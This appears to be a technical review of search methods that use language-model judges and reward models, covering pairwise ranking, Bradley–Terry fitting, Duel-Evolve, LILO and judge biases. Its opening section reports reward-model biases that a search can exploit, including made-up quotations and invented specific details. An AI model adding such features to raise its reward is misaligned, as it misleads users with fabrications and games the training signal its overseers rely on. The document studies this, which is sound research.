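### Which features survived

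Before the final test, Wang and colleagues checked the remaining features on held-out requests, correcting for the number of features tested, and removed by hand any that people wouldn't mind. This left 17 features from seven of the 20 topics. The final test covered all 17, using requests that no earlier stage had used and rewrites by GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. To pass, an effect had to be statistically significant for at least two of the three rewriters.

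Ten of the 17 features passed for both models, meaning that the reward model favoured the feature and the judge disfavoured it. They include a claim to learn continuously from conversations and a made-up quotation from a named official. Thirteen passed for the reward model, regardless of the judge's result, which is the relevant count when the only goal is a higher score. The other four had no confirmed effect on the reward, even though they had survived several rounds of filtering.

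In all four of those cases, the effect was largest with rewrites by GPT-5-mini, the only rewriter used in the search. For example, long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos seemed to raise the reward by 6.4 points when GPT-5-mini added them, but by only 0.3 with Claude and 1.0 with Grok. The search had probably selected partly for other changes that GPT-5-mini tends to make when it adds a feature. Such changes make a counterfactual test less reliable, so using a second rewriter earlier in the search could have saved some effort.

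A feature can also be worded too narrowly. After the search found the made-up quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader feature by hand, covering specific, invented details that aren't obviously false. It raised the reward by 2.5 points, about twice as much as the quotations did, so the bias toward quotations was real but apparently a special case of a larger one.

They also tested whether several rounds of variation work better than one. They compared three versions of the search, each testing 320 features in total. Five rounds did best, followed by three, and a single wide round did worst. This is weak evidence because they ran each version only once, but the history of the triple spaces suggests the same pattern.

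### What the model notices and what it misses

A search like this can't show how many biases it failed to find, so Wang and colleagues planted some. They changed a reward model's scores to favour a known feature: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, or a list. They then added random noise to the scores and checked whether the language model named the planted feature.

For the openings, it often did so even when the noise was so strong that the scores hardly reflected the feature. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't strictly look for what separates high scores from low ones. It also seems to draw on prior expectations, naming things that stand out to it or that it already associates with quality. All three planted features are familiar chatbot habits, so they would be easy to guess.

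Whether the model's expectations help depends on the task. Good expectations make up for a small or noisy batch, and a model that knows something about arithmetic will rightly ignore the word "Let's". But they're little use when the scorer rewards unusual features, and they can make an explanation seem based on the data when it isn't. One way to check is to shuffle the scores among the candidates and ask again; if the model names the same features, it isn't using the scores.

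The model also tended to miss features that nearly all or nearly none of the responses had, and did best when many responses had the feature and many lacked it. With only ten trials per condition, the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. If every instruction in a batch begins with "Let's", the batch contains no evidence about how other openings perform. A search can address this by adding candidates that deliberately lack a common feature, or by varying the features themselves, as happened with the triple spaces.

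### How many explanations fail

Wang and colleagues' 17 finalists had already passed several tests. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations that have not been filtered. A model reads two responses to the same request, knowing which one a reward model scored higher, and names features that might explain the difference. A rewriter then adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward.

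GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time across three reward models. Nearly half passed the first test alone, so testing in both directions removes many explanations that would otherwise look sound. Some failures may be due to clumsy edits by the rewriter. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a current model might do better.

He and colleagues then used the results to train small models (4 to 12 billion parameters) to prefer explanations that had passed the test over plausible ones that had failed it. The pass rate rose from 25–40% to 38–48%. This shows that explaining scores is partly a learnable skill, but even the trained models' explanations failed the test more often than they passed.

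### Comparing two candidates at a time

Testing every feature by editing takes many evaluations, so many searches instead pass the explanation to the generator as advice and rely on the scorer to reject any bad candidates that result. These systems differ mainly in what the model is given to compare.

*ReEvo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares two candidates at a time. It searches for heuristics, short programs that find good but not perfect solutions to problems such as planning a delivery route. A language model reads two programs, is told which did better, and writes a hint, called a short-term reflection, for combining them. A running summary of these hints, the long-term reflection, guides later changes to the best program found so far.

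Ye and colleagues tested the system on routes through 100 cities, removing one part at a time. A lower score means a shorter route. The full system scored 8.40, against 8.46 without the pairwise reflections and 8.61 without the long-term summary. When the prompt hid what the problem was, removing the pairwise reflections raised the score from 8.96 to 9.05, a difference much smaller than the spread of about 0.8. The pairwise reflections seem to have helped only slightly, if at all.

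In a separate experiment they turned off selection, so that every valid new program became a parent of the next one, however bad it was. The average length of a route through 50 cities was then 6.53 with reflections and 12.08 without. The scores without reflections varied enormously, so a few terrible programs may explain much of the gap. If so, the two results are consistent, because reflections help the generator avoid very bad programs that a full search would discard anyway. Ye and colleagues themselves caution that a large number of evaluations could hide the benefit of reflection. Their own searches tested at most 100 programs, with models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

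### Comparing groups

Two programs usually differ in many ways, so a single comparison can't show which difference mattered. *ReVEL* (Van, Nguyen et al., 2026) gives the model a group of programs rather than a pair. It clusters programs that have similar code and do well and badly on the same problem instances. Programs that are nearly alike but score differently narrow down the possible causes, much as a counterfactual pair does. *ReVEL* also forms mixed groups from different clusters to encourage new ideas. The model works on each group over several turns and receives the score of each new program before it writes the next.

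On routes through 50 cities, the full system's routes were 9.2% longer than those found by OR-Tools, a standard optimisation package. With other ways of grouping the programs, the gap was larger:

| Grouping | Gap to OR-Tools |
|---|---|
| By similarity, then adjusted by a language model | 9.2% |
| By similarity only | 11.8% |
| In pairs | 15.6% |
| At random | 16.0% |
| None | 17.6% |

Other results in the same work suggest a good deal of noise, so the table may not be reliable evidence that sensible groups help a lot or that pairs are hardly better than random groups. One setting controls how much similar performance counts relative to similar code. The gap was 14.1% at 0.4, 9.2% at 0.5 (the value used for the full system in the table), 16.0% at 0.6 and 12.5% at 0.8. There's no obvious reason for a real effect to vary so erratically.

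ReVEL also had mixed results against ReEvo, doing better on 50 and 200 cities and worse on 100. ReEvo, which works in pairs, had a gap of 11.6% on 50 cities, clearly better than the 15.6% for ReVEL's own version with pairs. So the table probably overstates the advantage of groups over pairs, though batching similar candidates still seems sensible.

### Recording what each edit changed

In a search over programs, the computer can work out part of the explanation without a language model. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* describes a system that compares each new program with its parent and records which functions and constants changed, along with the change in every measurement, such as accuracy or running cost. The generator receives the ten most recent records. When progress stalls, it also receives records that compare programs with the first one, which show the combined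 effect of a series of edits.

Each record serves as a small counterfactual test, because parent and child differ only in the listed parts and the search has already evaluated both. Unlike a written explanation, it can't misstate what changed. It can still mislead if an edit touches several functions at once, because the change in score can then be attributed only to the whole set, and a helpful edit can mask a harmful one.

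Adding the records to the search system AdaEvolve improved its results. Across 12 document collections, the final programs ranked search results 7.2% better on held-out queries. On ten of the collections, the version with records matched AdaEvolve's final training score within the 100 rounds, after a median of 31.

An experiment on three of the collections tested whether the gain came from showing the generator more measurements or from recording which edits had changed them. AdaEvolve alone scored 0.358 on held-out queries. Adding the measurements raised this to 0.382, and adding the records of edits raised it to 0.403. With three runs per collection, it is uncertain how much each addition contributed. On the biology collection, the version without the records did better, at 0.635 against 0.613.

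The advantage disappeared on the geometry problem of packing 26 circles into a square, where the two systems scored 2.617 and 2.619. That problem has only one measurement, and AdaEvolve already shows the generator how much that measurement changed after each edit.

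## Ranking candidates by comparison when there is no reliable score

Some tasks, such as writing letters of condolence, have no scores, so a search can't work out what would raise a score. If a judge ranks eight instructions for writing such letters, the quality of the ranking depends partly on how the search prompts the judge.

### Four ways to ask for an order

| Method | What the judge reads | What it returns | Calls for eight candidates |
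|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | One candidate | A number, such as 7 out of 10 | 8 |
| Ranked list | All eight | An order from best to worst | 1 |
| Groups | All eight | Good, bad or undecided for each | 1 |
| Pairwise comparison | Two candidates | The better of the two | 7 to 28 |

Scoring each candidate separately is the most convenient method in principle. If the judge's scale stays fixed, the optimiser can compare a candidate from round one with one from round twenty without calling the judge again. But the judge has to apply that scale consistently without seeing other candidates for reference.

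A judge can rank a list of candidates without a scale because it sees them all at once. However, the ranking covers only that batch, and the judge has to keep track of eight sets of letters.

Sorting candidates into good, bad and undecided groups requires less of the judge than ranking them all. Every good candidate counts as better than every bad one, so three good, three bad and two undecided candidates give nine ordered pairs out of a possible 28. The method gives no order within a group, and no information if every candidate gets the same label.

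In pairwise comparison, the model only has to choose between two candidates, which is usually the easiest question to answer, but the search needs more calls and a way to combine the answers.

### Ten candidates with almost the same score

When candidates are scored one at a time, their scores often bunch near the top of the scale. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in *You're Hired* when choosing language models to work as a team. An interviewer model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked ten candidate models four questions each and rated their answers from 1 to 10. The instructions reserved 9 and above for technically flawless answers. All ten candidates got 9 or 9.5, although their answers visibly differed in quality.

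When a judge gives ten candidates only two distinct scores, at least 20 of the 45 pairs are ties, and choosing the best three becomes mostly random. A likely cause of the ties is that the judge sees one fluent, competent answer at a time, with no better answer to compare it with.

Cao and colleagues fixed the bunching by showing the interviewer up to ten anonymous transcripts side by side. They told it to look for concrete differences, such as a missed edge case, and to repeat a score only when two candidates were indistinguishable. Spreading the scores out doesn't guarantee that they are right. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and a current judge may use more of the scale.

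Well-spread scores can also mislead. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four models grade solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10, with each model grading every solution 64 times. Two models gave 53% of the wrong solutions a score above their own average for that problem. Repeating the grading reduces random variation but can't remove an error the judge makes every time. Many of the wrong solutions that fooled one judge were polished arguments that left out a crucial step.

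Son and colleagues test candidate solutions instead of asking a model to judge them. They give a candidate solution to a model as a worked example, then measure how well the model solves related problems whose answers are known. A correct solution should contain a method that also works on the related problems. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked solution was correct 76% of the time when ranked by this test and 67% when ranked by direct grading.

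The test needs related problems of suitable difficulty. On easier contest problems, direct grading by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did better than the test (94% against 86%), probably because the model could often solve the related problems without help. It's hard to think of an equivalent test for the condolence letters, so the search still needs a judge.

### A test on peptides, crystals and molecules

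An experiment from October 2026 compared all four methods on the same pairs of candidates. De Santi, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-to-Flow Distillation*, tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 on three kinds of scientific design. The models judged:

- peptides (short chains of amino acids), by how strongly their water-repelling and water-attracting parts would sit on opposite sides of a helix;
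- crystals, by how stable they would be;
- small molecules, by how readily they would dissolve in an oily liquid rather than in water.

Software can calculate each of these properties, so every judgement had a reference value to check against. The models saw only a description of each design and could not run any calculations.

The model was instructed to leave larger gaps between scores where the property differed more, but the gaps were often far from the true differences. A search therefore can't assume that a rise from 60 to 80 is twice the improvement of a rise from 60 to 70.

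All four methods nevertheless picked the better of two designs more often than chance, including the separate scores when De Santi and colleagues used them only to order the designs. The problem in this experiment was therefore the size of the gaps between scores, and keeping only the order avoided it. However, a judge can beat chance and still get many pairs wrong.

The three methods that use less compute matched the accuracy of direct pairwise comparison, and in some settings exceeded it. De Santi and colleagues chose the grouping method for their system, which uses a language model's judgements to train a specialised generator of peptides or molecules. The language model sorts each batch of designs into good, bad and undecided in one pass, and the generator learns to favour the good designs over the bad ones.

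In one test, the goal was to find peptides that can enter cells. A separate predictor, not used in training, rated the peptides at 9% before training and 69% afterwards. The best rival method, which optimised a learned reward, reached 57%. These are computer predictions, not laboratory results, but they suggest that rough groups can guide a search well.

The system must also handle batches in which every candidate is bad. For one very specific kind of molecule, 38,500 samples from the original generator included no successes, so judging them against the final goal would have put them all in one group. The language model therefore set easier goals first and tightened them as the generator improved. In the sixth round, the generator produced a molecule that met the full description. A ranked list avoids empty groups, but its top candidate may be only slightly better than the rest of a bad batch.

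### Turning comparisons into a ranking

The simplest way to combine pairwise verdicts is to count wins. This is unfair when candidates face different opponents, because a win over a strong candidate counts the same as a win over a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, corrects for this. It gives each candidate $i$ a positive strength $s_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

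A candidate with three times its opponent's strength wins 75% of their comparisons. Only the ratios matter, so doubling every strength changes nothing.

Suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons, and B beats C in three of four, but A is never compared with C. The best-fitting strengths under the Bradley–Terry model are 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so the model predicts that A would beat C in 9 out of 10 comparisons. Counting wins would have put B first, because B won four of its eight comparisons and A won three of its four.

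To find the strengths, a program starts by setting them all equal and then repeatedly applies

$$s_i = \frac{W_i}{\sum_j \dfrac{n_{ij}}{s_i + s_j}}$$

where $W_i$ is the number of wins for $i$ and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ and $j$ met. The bottom of the fraction is larger for a candidate that faced weak opponents, so the same number of wins earns it less. For A in the example, this gives $3 \div (4/12) = 9$, as it should. When the strengths stop changing, they are the ones that make the observed verdicts most probable.

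Many programs use the logarithm of the strength, $\theta_i = \ln s_i$. The chance of winning then depends on the difference between two values:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Developers often train reward models with the same formula, using a neural network to calculate $\theta$ from the text of a response.

The basic method gives an infinite strength to any candidate that has never lost, even if its only comparison was a lucky win. It can't put two groups of candidates on a common scale if no member of one has been compared with a member of the other. It also assumes that a single number can describe each candidate's quality, so it can't represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If each of those verdicts occurred once, it would give all three candidates equal strengths.

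More verdicts make the estimated strengths more precise, but the strengths still measure only the judge's preference. If a judge always prefers the longer letter of condolence, the model will rank the letters by length with high confidence.

### How many comparisons eight candidates need

With eight candidates, the search could compare every pair, sort the candidates or hold a knockout tournament.

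| Method | Comparisons for 8 | Comparisons for 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 4,950 | Full order |
| Merge sort | At most 17 | At most 573 | Full order |
| Knockout | 7 | 99 | One winner |

Merge sort first splits the candidates into four pairs and orders each pair, which takes four comparisons. It then merges the pairs into two ordered groups of four, using at most three comparisons for each, and merges those groups using at most seven. It saves comparisons by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, A would also beat C. It never repeats a comparison, so a wrong verdict carries through to the final ranking.

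A knockout among eight candidates needs only seven comparisons because each one eliminates a candidate, but it provides little information about the losing candidates. With a random draw, even a perfect judge has a three in seven chance of eliminating the second-best candidate before the final, because it can meet the best candidate in an earlier round.

Imperfect judges make a knockout much less reliable. Suppose the better candidate wins each comparison 75% of the time, independently of the others. The best of the eight has to win three times in a row, and the chance of that is

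$$0.75^3 \approx 0.42$$

The knockout finds the best candidate only 42% of the time, but choosing at random would find it 12.5% of the time.

Comparing all 28 pairs once and keeping the candidate with the most wins does little better, selecting the best candidate roughly 45% of the time if ties are broken at random. The best candidate wins 5.25 of its seven comparisons on average, but the second-best wins 4.75, so the second-best often finishes ahead by chance. The extra comparisons also rank all the candidates, which is useful if the search needs several parents for the next round.

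If the goal is a single winner, repeating the knockout comparisons works better. When each match is the best of three, the better candidate wins it 84% of the time, and the best of the eight wins the tournament 60% of the time. This takes about 17 comparisons on average if the search skips the third comparison whenever the first two agree. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent between repeats. Repeating a comparison doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

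Real judges probably find a large difference in quality easier to see than a small one, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Comparing an excellent candidate with a terrible one then gives almost no information, because the result is nearly certain in advance. A search with a limited budget should compare candidates that could still turn out to be the best.

### How Duel-Evolve chooses pairs and parents

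A system published in February 2026 builds a whole search on this principle. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL-EVOLVE*, use one language model both to write the candidates and to compare them. Each candidate is an attempt at a single problem, such as a solution to a maths question or a program. After the model has written a first batch, the search repeats these steps:

1. **Estimate strengths.** A program fits a Bradley–Terry model to every verdict so far. Each candidate gets an estimated strength and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.
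2. **Choose pairs.** For each candidate, the program draws a random number from a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a width that matches the uncertainty. It then pairs the candidates with the highest draws.
3. **Compare.** The model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped. The program keeps the verdict only if the same candidate wins both times, which guards against position bias.
4. **Choose parents.** The program makes new random draws and selects candidates with high ones, adding some recent candidates that are still uncertain.
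5. **Write new candidates.** The model sees the parents with their estimated strengths and writes improved versions.

The random draws in steps 2 and 4 are a form of Thompson sampling, a standard way to divide a budget between good options and poorly known ones. Suppose candidate A has an estimated log-strength of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and candidate B has 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.8. B's draw will be higher than A's about 31% of the time, so B will get further comparisons. A candidate at −1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2 will almost never draw higher than A, so it will use few comparisons.

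To estimate the strengths, the program looks for the values of $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{verdicts}} \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{\text{winner}} - \theta_{\text{loser}})}} \; - \; \frac{1}{2\tau^2} \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first part favours strengths that make the observed verdicts probable. The second pulls every strength towards zero, more strongly when $\tau$ is small, which keeps an undefeated candidate's strength finite. A new candidate therefore rises only a little after one lucky win and needs several wins to reach the top.

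The program also stops comparing a candidate when an optimistic estimate of its strength is below a pessimistic estimate of the leader's. It keeps the past verdicts on that candidate because they still provide information about its opponents. At the end, it returns the candidate with the highest estimated strength.

### What Duel-Evolve achieved

Karlekar and colleagues tested the method on 150 multiple-choice maths problems from MathBench, using Google's small Gemma-3-4b model. Each round produced 12 new solutions from six parents, and the search had no access to the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten rounds and ended at 94% after 150 rounds. The strongest alternative was more than 20 points behind.

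Another version generated many independent solutions and chose among them by the same kind of comparison, but didn't write new solutions from the best ones. On the maths problems, it did about as well as a simple vote among sampled answers. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from using the comparisons to guide new attempts rather than from picking a winner at the end.

With the larger Gemma-3-27b, Duel-Evolve solved 37% of 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, over 12 points more than GEPA and Feedback Descent, which pairs each comparison with a critique. Choosing among independent programs was more competitive here. Every method that worked in rounds could use the results of one to four public tests per problem, so the programming searches weren't entirely without scores.

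The comparison with other methods is by number of rounds, but the amount of computation per round can differ greatly between methods. On the programming problems, for example, Duel-Evolve wrote up to 40 new programs in each round and also ran the comparisons. The gaps might have been smaller if every method had used the same number of model calls. Both Gemma models are also small by current standards, so the results show more about what comparisons can add to a weak model than to a strong one.

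Karlekar and colleagues argue that the method works because choosing the better of two answers is usually easier than writing a correct one. This is plausible for maths, where a careful reader can notice a mistake that the writer missed. They acknowledge that the search will amplify any consistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't fix this, since a confident wrong answer can win from either position. They expect the problem to be worse for open-ended writing, which would include the letters of condolence.

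### How LILO turns written feedback into comparisons

In Duel-Evolve, the preferences come from the language model itself. They can also come from a person, with the model interpreting them. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for problems in which several results matter and nobody has a formula for combining them. For example, an engineer may want a car to be both light and safe in a crash. The engineer might struggle to rate each design out of 100, but could easily write "Anything under 1,700 kg is fine; after that I only care about safety."

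The system first asks the person about their general goals. It then tests a batch of designs, and the language model asks two questions about the results. Using all the answers so far, the model labels which design the person would probably prefer in each of up to 64 pairs of tested designs. Twenty tested designs make 190 possible pairs, and a sentence like the engineer's could give the model enough information to label many of them.

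A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimates the person's *utility*, meaning their overall satisfaction, for every possible design. The chance that the person prefers result $y$ to result $y'$ is

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \Phi\left(\frac{g(y) - g(y')}{\sqrt{2}\,\lambda}\right)$$

where $g$ is the utility, $\lambda$ is the amount of noise in the labels and $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution. In practice, the curve is very similar to the one in the Bradley–Terry model.

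The more important difference is that LILO's Gaussian process assumes that similar designs have similar utility, so it can predict the utility of an untested design and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. A standard optimisation rule uses both to choose the next batch, so the language model normally doesn't propose designs. Duel-Evolve estimates strengths only for existing candidates and uses the language model to propose better ones. LILO's approach works well when a design is a short list of numbers, such as the thicknesses of car parts, but it would be much harder to apply to a prompt or a program.

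Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO on ten problems, including car design, indoor climate and the design of small neural networks. It improved faster than systems in which a language model proposed the designs directly. In the early rounds, it also beat ordinary optimisers that received two exact ratings or two error-free comparisons per round, but those optimisers caught up later. In a separate test, one written message per round could do as well as 8 to 16 comparisons or exact ratings.

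Results with real users may be worse than these. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the user and had a written description of the true utility function. Its answers were probably clearer and more consistent than a real engineer's, and the same model also interpreted them.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also had the language model estimate each design's utility directly as a number between 0 and 1. The search did worse than with pairwise labels and was less reliable at choosing the best design. With pairwise labels, focusing the comparisons on designs that might be the best worked better than choosing pairs at random, and the advantage grew as the budget fell from 32 labels to 8.

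### When direct scores were just as good

Pairwise comparison doesn't always beat direct scoring. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match online profiles that belong to the same person. The models proposed one match for each profile, and the researchers needed to rank the matches by how likely they were to be right, to discard the doubtful ones.

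One experiment split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later profile for each user. GPT-5-mini, a small model, compared two proposed matches between profiles at a time and chose the more plausible one. The comparisons followed a Swiss-system tournament, in which each round pairs competitors with similar records and nobody is eliminated. After each round, a program updated the Bradley–Terry ratings. The tournament had 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons, about 37,500 in total, whereas comparing all pairs would have taken about 12.5 million.

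This ranking was much better than one based on how similar the profiles' embeddings were. When the researchers limited the matches so that 99% were correct, they could still link about a third of the users.

In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched users across Reddit communities about films. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, read the full text of each proposed match, reasoned about it at length and gave a numerical confidence that the match was right. Sorting the matches by comparison ranked them no better than these confidence scores did.

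The two results are compatible. In the first experiment, the comparisons replaced a crude measure of similarity, while in the second the alternative was direct scoring by a strong model that read each match closely. If the sorting again used GPT-5-mini, the weaker judge may have cancelled out any advantage of asking an easier question. A search that can use a strong judge should therefore try its direct scores before running a tournament. Direct scores, unlike a tournament, also work for a single candidate.

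## How accurate model rankings are

Direct scores and tournaments both fail if the judge ranks the worse candidate higher. The judge may favour longer text, its own text, or text in a particular position in the prompt. It may also give contradictory judgements or fail to identify the better candidate. These errors need different measurements, and correcting one can leave the others uncorrected.

### Position bias

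*Position bias* is a tendency to favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt. Researchers can measure it without an answer key, because reordering the candidates shouldn't change the verdict. *Grade Score* (Iourovitski, 2024) rotates the options so that each one occupies each position once. With four options, the judge answers four times. A judge that always picks the first position will pick four different options, while one with a firm preference will pick the same option each time. Telling judges to avoid order bias had mixed results on the models of 2024.

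The order in which options are presented still affects newer models' judgments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests how well models judge research proposals. Swapping the order of the two proposals in a pair changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped. Suppose a judge gives condolence letter A a 65% chance of being better than letter B when A comes first, and 45% when A comes second. Duel-Evolve keeps only consistent verdicts, so it would discard this pair. Averaging the two results gives A a 55% chance, a slight preference. Discarding is safer when a wrong verdict would replace a good current candidate, while averaging keeps weak information that can add up over many comparisons.

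Neither remedy makes a poor judge accurate. The models whose probabilities changed most with the order also tended to score worse on TASTE, even though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. Sensitivity to order may partly be a sign that the judge has little other basis for its choice.

### Equal quality, different decisions

Two candidates can be listed in only two orders, but eight can be listed in 40,320, so a search can try only a few of them. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order matters when a model scores many candidates in one prompt. In their main task, a model graded 100 passages for relevance to a query, 20 at a time, and a program kept the passages above a threshold. They repeated this with the passages in ten random orders.

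Five judges trained from the same small model, Qwen3-4B, scored within 0.010 of each other for ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1. But the passages they kept changed with the order by different amounts. The overlap between the sets kept under different orders, measured as the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. If a search kept ten candidates each time, an overlap of 0.66 would mean that about two of the ten changed with the order.

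The quality measure did not show this because it depends only on the order of the top ten passages and hardly changes when two similar passages swap places. A threshold depends on the exact scores, so a small change in a score near the threshold can add or drop a passage.

The order of the responses to a request also affected which one a model chose as best. For 65% of requests, an off-the-shelf model chose correctly in some of the ten orders and incorrectly in others.

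Frohmann and colleagues compared several remedies on the passage task:

| Judge | Overlap of kept sets |
|---|---|
| Off the shelf, one order | 0.44 |
| Off the shelf, scores averaged over ten orders | 0.71 |
| Trained on scores from one order | 0.66 |
| Trained on scores averaged over ten orders | 0.74 |
| Trained with a consistency penalty | 0.84 |

Averaging when the judge is in use multiplies the cost of every ranking by ten. Training on averaged scores moves that cost into the preparation of the training data. The consistency penalty needs only one set of target scores, because it works on the judge's own disagreements. During training, the model scores the same passages in two orders and minimises

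$$\text{mean}\,(s_1 - y)^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}\,\frac{(s_1 - \bar{s})^2 + (s_2 - \bar{s})^2}{2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are a passage's scores in the two orders, $\bar{s}$ is their average, $y$ is the target score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first part keeps the scores tied to relevance. Without it, the model could satisfy the penalty by giving every passage the same score.

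Training requires access to the model's weights, so a search that uses a commercial judge has to average over orders instead. GPT-5.4 ranked better than any of the trained judges, but its rankings from single orders had an overlap of only 0.71.

The study also found that pre-sorting a batch too large for one prompt can make grades inconsistent. The 100 passages arrived roughly sorted by relevance, so cutting the list into five blocks put passages of similar quality together, and the same grade then stood for different levels of relevance in different blocks. Assigning passages to the blocks in turn, so that every block contained a mixture, raised the off-the-shelf model's ranking quality from 0.37 to 0.42 but did not make the kept sets more stable.

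### Cycles

A judge contradicts itself when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it has compared every pair among $n$ candidates, and candidate $i$ has $w_i$ wins, the number of such cycles is

$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i - 1)}{2}$$

The first term counts all sets of three candidates. The second counts the sets without a cycle, because each of those has exactly one that beats the other two.

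Eight candidates make 56 sets of three. A judge that picks at random between each pair produces a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) in a quarter of these sets, or 14 on average. A judge that is right 75% of the time, with independent errors, still produces cycles in about 19% of them, or 10.5 on average. A judge that always prefers the longer candidate produces none, unless two candidates are the same length. The number of cycles therefore measures a judge's consistency and is a poor guide to its accuracy.

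Cycles can also arise without any randomness. Suppose a judge prefers whichever of two letters is better on at least two of three qualities:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Personal detail | C | A | B |

Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle when a model judges outputs on several qualities and prefers the one that wins on most of them. For example, A might beat B on warmth and detail, B beat C on warmth and brevity, and C beat A on brevity and detail. Repeating the comparisons would give the same cycle. Deciding how much each quality counts resolves it, for example by scoring the three separately and adding the scores with fixed weights. Asking for a ranked list hides the conflict, because the model has to put the outputs in some order.

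### Preference for its own text and for long text

Judges can also favour text they wrote themselves. Measuring this *self-preference* requires an independent standard, such as human verdicts or an answer key, because the judge's own text may be better. The bias is how much the judge favours its own text beyond what the standard supports.

When one model writes every candidate, authorship alone gives none of them an advantage. Self-preference matters more when several models write candidates, or when the search compares a person's original prompt with a model's rewrites.

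A model that judges its own work may also repeat the mistakes it made when writing it. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which other models judged a small model's solutions in its place. This could reduce the systematic part of the ranking errors. One of these judges was a larger model from the same family, so greater skill may explain some of the gain.

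Researchers can measure a judge's preference for length or style by adding sentences with no new content, or changing only the tone, and checking whether the verdict changes. The same kind of edit can be used to test features of high-scoring candidates.

One way to correct for length bias is to estimate the effect of length from many verdicts and subtract it when calculating each candidate's strength. This can overcorrect. For example, if better letters are longer because they contain more personal detail, the correction penalises them for that detail. Asking the generator to write to a fixed length avoids the problem when the task allows it.

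### What more votes can fix

Buvanesh and colleagues use a simple formula to separate random errors, which repeated comparisons reduce, from consistent ones, which they don't. Take a pair with one correct and one incorrect solution, and let $p$ be the chance that the judge ranks the incorrect one higher. Then

$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

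The variance is near zero when the judge nearly always gives the same verdict, even a wrong one, but the squared bias is near zero only when the verdict is nearly always right.

Suppose the judge misranks one pair 30% of the time and another pair 70% of the time. Taking the majority of nine independent votes lowers the first error rate to 10% and raises the second to 90%. The verdicts become much more consistent, but the average error rate stays at 50%.

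Buvanesh and colleagues had two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, choose the best of 128 of their own solutions to maths, coding and puzzle problems. In their method, SCORPIO, the model scores random groups of four solutions together. The program then reshuffles the groups, repeats the scoring several times and averages the results.

On maths and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points above that of the strongest alternative. On code, the methods were about equal. Across all the tests, though, the 128 solutions included a correct one about 14 points more often than the chosen solution was correct.

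More scoring didn't close that gap, because although variance generally kept falling, bias fell at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating from this trend, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern when choosing among eight attempts at computer tasks. Its accuracy levelled off about nine percentage points below the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

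Scoring solutions in groups produced less bias than scoring them one at a time, so comparing solutions can correct some errors that scoring them repeatedly can't. On code, though, groups of eight produced more bias than smaller groups, perhaps because longer comparisons are harder.

Repeating comparisons during a search can reveal inconsistent verdicts, but checking whether consistent verdicts are correct requires some candidates whose true order is known.

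### Using probabilities instead of verdicts

A language model can rank candidates without giving a verdict. As it reads a text, it assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and a program can use those probabilities as a score. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) tested this on 1,323 scientific papers. For each paper, the model received the background and research question, followed by one of 16 hypotheses, only one of which was the paper's own.

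Their main score was the average surprise per token:

$$S(h) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(x_t \mid \text{background, question}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in hypothesis $h$, and $x_t$ is its $t$-th token. A lower score means the hypothesis was more predictable to the model. The model processes each hypothesis separately, so their order can't affect the result. Averaging over tokens stops long hypotheses from scoring worse merely because they are long.

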